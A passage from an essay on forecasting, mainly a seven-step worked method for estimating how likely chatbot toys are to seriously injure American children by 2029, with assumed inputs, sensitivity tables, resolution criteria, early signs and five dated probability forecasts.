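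Orben also points out that when evidence fails to support an alarm, critics are often told that the true effects will appear only after more time. This applies to the verdicts here, because "not yet" is a fair verdict on an undated prediction but can be repeated for decades.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have erred in the other direction. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments like Tetlock's, were among the furthest off. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment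 or economic output.

Leventov's predictions fit the same pattern. The voices and memories arrived when he predicted, but the social damage he expected from them has not been shown. Predicting from base rates seems to work better for changes in a population than for the abilities of a fast-improving technology. However, Todd covers only a year and a half, and large social effects may take longer to appear.

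Some of the most important claims can't be settled by waiting. For example, nobody can observe whether teenagers would have been happier without chatbots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else did, among the remaining challenges.

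The record is too small to rank the seven kinds of reasoning. Only a few of the 17 claims in the table included a date or a probability, and several people used more than one kind of reasoning. They also borrowed from each other, as Bennet did from Harris, Fowler and Marcus. A different choice of examples could make any of the seven look better or worse.

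## How to forecast harm from the next product

Companies now put chatbots into stuffed animals, dolls and toy robots, and market some of them for children as young as 3. Campaigners have warned of harm, as they did with My AI, and again few have given a date or a probability. A safety team, regulator or forecaster could do better in seven steps:

1. Name the users and what they will use the product for.
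2. List the possible harms, from the most severe to the mildest.
3. Estimate how many people will use the product, what share of them are vulnerable, how often it fails them, and how likely a case is to become public.
4. Write resolution criteria for individual cases and for population averages.
5. Give each forecast a probability and a date.
6. Name early signs and decide in advance what each would change.
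7. Set review dates that allow for the reporting lag.

Chatbot toys used by American children under 13, up to the end of 2029, make a good test of the method.

### Users and uses

In November 2026, a coalition of more than 155 child safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as 3 but set the age range at 16 to 18. A forecaster should therefore base predictions on who will play with a toy rather than on the age range the seller enters.

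How a child uses the product matters as much as the child's age. A 4-year-old who asks a toy bear for a story runs different risks from a 10-year-old who confides in a robot. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), nearly one in five parents wanted AI toys or devices to act as friends or give emotional comfort, so some families will buy them for their children to confide in.

The most common mistake at this step is to name a company instead of a use. Someone who in 2023 had forecast harm only from My AI would have missed every death in the lawsuits. The mistake becomes clear when the expected harm occurs with a rival's product and so falls outside the forecast.

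### Possible harms

The most severe harm on the list for toys is death or an injury that needs hospital treatment after a child follows a toy's directions. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys in 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, told researchers where to find dangerous household items. Both also gave sexually explicit answers, which belong lower on the list with distress.

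On privacy, Daily Voice reports that two other toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. One of them also photographed a researcher while in a mode that its maker says prevents new photos.

The harms that are mildest for each child could affect the most children. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) quotes Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, who expected the toys to create false trust and to displace children's time with people and play "with all their senses". *AI chatbots want to be friends — or more — with your kid* (Yuen, 2026) recounts that one Costco customer gave a toy robot five stars and mentioned that her younger son was jealous of the time his 10-year-old brother spent with it.

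Forecasters can easily make the mistake of copying this list from the last product. Suicide dominates the lawsuits over harm to teenagers, but it is far rarer among young children, who are more likely to hurt themselves by accident. If every harm on the list has already appeared in a lawsuit, the forecaster has probably not thought enough about the new users.

### Four estimates

The expected number of public cases is the product of four estimates:

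Expected public cases = users × share vulnerable × serious failures per vulnerable user × chance that a case becomes public

Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| American children under 13 who regularly talk to a chatbot toy at some time in 2027–2029 | 3 million |
| Share who might act on a dangerous reply with no adult nearby | 10% |
| Serious injuries or deaths to which a toy's replies contribute, per vulnerable child | 1 in 10,000 |
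| Chance that such a case becomes public | 1 in 50 |

Sales figures give only loose support for the 3 million. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) cites a market research estimate that companies sold 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025. MarketPublishers' *Global AI Interactive Toys Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) puts production that year at about 34 million. But Curio, a toymaker, describes sales in China of around 200,000 a month from May 2025, a rate of 2.4 million a year. The larger figures may include many toys that respond to a child but can't hold a conversation. Children also stop using some toys soon after getting them.

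There are roughly 40 million Americans aged 3 to 12, so the assumption means about one in thirteen will use such a toy regularly. New bans will reduce the number somewhat. California's law prohibits making or selling toys with companion chatbots until 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026), and Governor Hochul signed a five-year ban in New York on 24 November 2026 (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026). The two states have about a sixth of the American population, so even perfect enforcement would change the estimate by much less than the uncertainty over sales.

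When estimating what share of children are vulnerable, forecasters have to define vulnerability for the specific harm. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey that counts children as vulnerable if they have special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. That definition may be reasonable for emotional dependence, but it does not identify a 4-year-old who is alone near the kitchen.

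The failure rate is the hardest input to estimate. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the AI toy outputs in its tests inappropriate. That is a share of replies, while the formula uses serious injuries per child. Putting 27% into the formula would give 81,000 injuries and 1,620 public cases, but no serious injury to a child appears to have become public. The campaign of November 2026 relied on tests and sales listings. Nobody has measured how often a child raises a dangerous subject, the toy answers badly, the child acts on the answer, and no adult steps in, all of which must happen for an inappropriate reply to injure a child.

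A five-minute test underestimates the failure rate of a toy that a child uses for months. The safety filters of the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on. Testers can detect this by plotting the failure rate against conversation length. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, the test was too short.

The chance of publicity could also be higher than one in fifty, because parents usually know when a small child has had an accident, and the toy's maker may have a record of the conversation. It could be lower, because a 4-year-old may be unable to repeat what the toy said, and the parents may never think to check.

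### The arithmetic

With these assumptions, 300,000 vulnerable children would suffer 30 serious injuries or deaths, and the expected number of public cases would be 0.6.

If each of the 30 cases independently has a 98% chance of staying private, the chance that all of them do is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The chance of at least one public case is therefore about 45%. The public would probably hear of no case, even though 30 children had been seriously hurt.

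Because the formula multiplies the inputs, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the result. The last column assumes that one million American children have already used these toys, and that half of any cases that will become public would be public by now.

| Inputs | Expected public cases | Chance of at least one | Chance of no public case so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input ten times lower | 0.06 | 6% | 99% |
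| As assumed | 0.6 | 45% | 90% |
| One input ten times higher | 6 | 99.8% | 37% |

A forecaster who finds the three rows equally believable should average their probabilities, which gives about 50%. Averaging the expected numbers of cases first gives 2.22 cases and a probability of 89%, which is far too high because the highest estimate dominates the average.

No public case has appeared so far, which makes the lower estimates more likely. Multiplying each row's one-third weight by the chance in its last column, then rescaling the weights to total 100%, gives 44% to the low row, 40% to the middle row and 16% to the high row. With these weights, the average chance of at least one public case falls to about 37%. Some families will also link an accident to a toy that didn't contribute to it, which raises the chance slightly, so 40% seems a reasonable final figure.

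However, cases may not be independent. Three of the four toys that PIRG tested in 2025 relied on some version of ChatGPT, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), so one bad update to a widely used model could make many toys worse on the same day. A first lawsuit would also prompt other parents to check their children's toys. If cases cluster in this way, a forecast that assumes independence will put the chance of at least one case slightly too high and the chance of at least ten much too low. A sign of clustering is a public record with no cases for years and then several within weeks.

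### Criteria for cases and for averages

A forecaster has to state what will happen, where and when, and describe the evidence that would count. "AI toys could injure a child" is only a warning. To test the wording, the forecaster can ask a critic and a defender of the toys to judge whether the same invented news story would fulfill the forecast. If they disagree, the criteria need more work.

A forecaster should check that the laws' definitions fit the harm before using them. California counts a physical product as a toy if a company designs, makes or markets it for under-16s to play with. Its ban covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's ban also depends on the kind of relationship the software is designed to sustain, according to GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026). A toy bear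 that keeps no record of past conversations might fall outside both laws and still direct a child to something dangerous. A better definition for forecasting injuries is any toy that sellers promote for children under 13 and that composes its own replies, which excludes toys that only play recorded lines.

Forecasts about population averages need a different kind of evidence, which may not exist. The national surveys that tracked teenagers' depression leave out almost everyone under 13. The National Survey of Children's Health, a government survey of parents, covers anxiety in children aged 3 and older, but it was not designed to detect the effects of AI toys.

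The survey would also miss a fairly large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of children have an anxiety problem, that 3 million of 40 million use chatbot toys, and that the toys raise the users' risk by a quarter. The toys would then cause 75,000 extra cases, but the national rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. A forecaster can spot this problem at the planning stage by calculating the smallest effect the survey could detect.

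Detecting smaller effects requires studies of the children who use the toys. Spichak describes one by researchers at the University of Cambridge, who watched 14 children and their parents play with a toy called Gabbo. When a 5-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", it reminded the child to follow "the guidelines provided". When another child said it was bedtime, Gabbo said it did not sleep. These exchanges show that the toy responded poorly to affection and pretend play, but a study of 14 children can't show how months of such replies affect a child. The Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies, all from 2019 to 2022.

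### Early signs and review dates

An early sign helps only if the forecaster decided in advance which estimate it would change. Otherwise, any news can seem to confirm what they already believed.

| Early sign | Estimate it would change |
|---|---|
| A large toymaker releases a chatbot toy for young children | More users |
| Retailers remove toys, and the toys stay off sale | Fewer users |
| Surveys find many children using the toys alone | Larger vulnerable share |
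| The same toys do better or worse in long tests each year | Lower or higher failure rate |
| A family sues, or a regulator orders a recall | Higher chance of publicity |

Some of these signs have already appeared. Mattel, one of the largest toymakers, has a partnership with OpenAI, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed toys that PIRG had flagged. Days later the coalition still found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon, so the removals probably had little effect on the number of users.

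Repeated tests of two toys found that one improved and the other did not. FoloToy suspended sales of its Kumma bear in 2025 after PIRG's researchers got it to talk about sex and dangerous items. In 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats. Alilo also promised a review after the 2025 tests, but its bunny failed again. A forecaster could therefore lower the estimated failure rate for Kumma but not for toys in general.

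The number of articles warning of harm is a poor indicator of actual harm, because PIRG publishes its toy report every November and newspapers cover it before Christmas. You can recognize this kind of indicator when it rises every year but none of the four estimates changes.

January is a good time for a yearly review because it comes after the holiday sales and PIRG's tests. A forecast about injuries up to the end of 2029 can get a provisional score in January 2030, but the final score should wait until the end of 2031, because the longest lag in the lawsuits over teenagers was 22 months. If new cases from before 2030 are still appearing in late 2031, the two-year wait was too short.

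### Data that companies could release

Company data would improve estimates of the failure rate most, since outsiders can already make rough guesses about sales. The most useful figure would be the number of serious failures per thousand hours of conversation, broken down by the child's age and the length of the conversation. The company should also report how many conversations it checked and how. Most of these toys depend on a remote server, so their makers should also be able to tell how many are in regular use.

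Companies could also publish the date of each design change, which would let researchers compare failure rates before and after it. Neugnot-Cerioli describes time limits, reminders that the chatbot is not a person, and crisis responses as features that can be quantified.

The strongest objection is children's privacy. A toy may record a child in a bedroom, along with siblings and visitors who never agreed to it. Removing names doesn't make the recording anonymous. Companies could publish totals and let approved researchers examine samples on a secure system, but even a small leak could do serious harm.

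Companies also worry that rivals will learn from the data and that lawyers will use it against them. Fear of lawsuits could make safety worse by giving companies a reason not to look for failures. Honest companies would also look bad at first, because a toymaker that checks every conversation will report more failures than one that checks a hundred. A common testing method and independent audits would reduce this problem but not remove it.

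From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to send yearly reports, without personal information, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The reports may contain little about toys, because California will have banned those with companion chatbots. The ban may protect children there, but it also removes a possible source of evidence about whether the toys are dangerous. The version of New York's ban that lawmakers passed in June 2026 included a task force to study the toys' effect on development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

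### Five forecasts to score

Only the probability of a public injury comes from the formula. The other probabilities are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can write down a different number now and compare Brier scores later.

The forecast about state bans starts from two laws. A Maryland bill has already failed, and Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* notes that Congress also has a bill. A federal law might encourage the states or override them. The forecast about tests starts from PIRG's 2026 result, in which two of seven toys failed badly. Better models should lower that share, but new and cheap toys keep coming out.

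AI toys could plausibly benefit children. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) says the Cambridge researchers found that the toys could support language and communication. PIRG itself sees possible benefits for learning, according to The National (2025). Spichak also cites research in which children anxious about reading found it easier with a robot. The main doubt is whether anyone will complete a large enough trial in time.

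The last forecast is that the national average will not measurably change. It gets the highest probability because a survey would miss even tens of thousands of extra cases of anxiety. If it comes true, that will be weak evidence that the toys are safe.

| Forecast | Final scoring date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An American child under 13 will die or need hospital treatment for an injury by the end of 2029, and a relative, journalist or court filing will publish replies from a chatbot toy that bear on it | 31 December 2031 | 40% |
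| At least four American states will have a ban on selling chatbot toys for children in force on 31 December 2029 | 31 January 2030 | 60% |
| In the last test of five or more chatbot toys that an independent consumer group publishes in 2029, at least a quarter will give sexually explicit answers or directions to dangerous items (void if no group publishes one) | 31 January 2030 | 45% |
| A randomised trial with at least 100 children under 13, published by the end of 2029, will find that at least four weeks with a chatbot toy improved language or reading more than the comparison did | 31 January 2030 | 35% |
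| The share of American children aged 3 to 11 whose parents report a current anxiety problem in the National Survey of Children's Health will be no more than two percentage points higher in 2029 than in 2026 (void if the survey stops) | 31 December 2031 | 85% |
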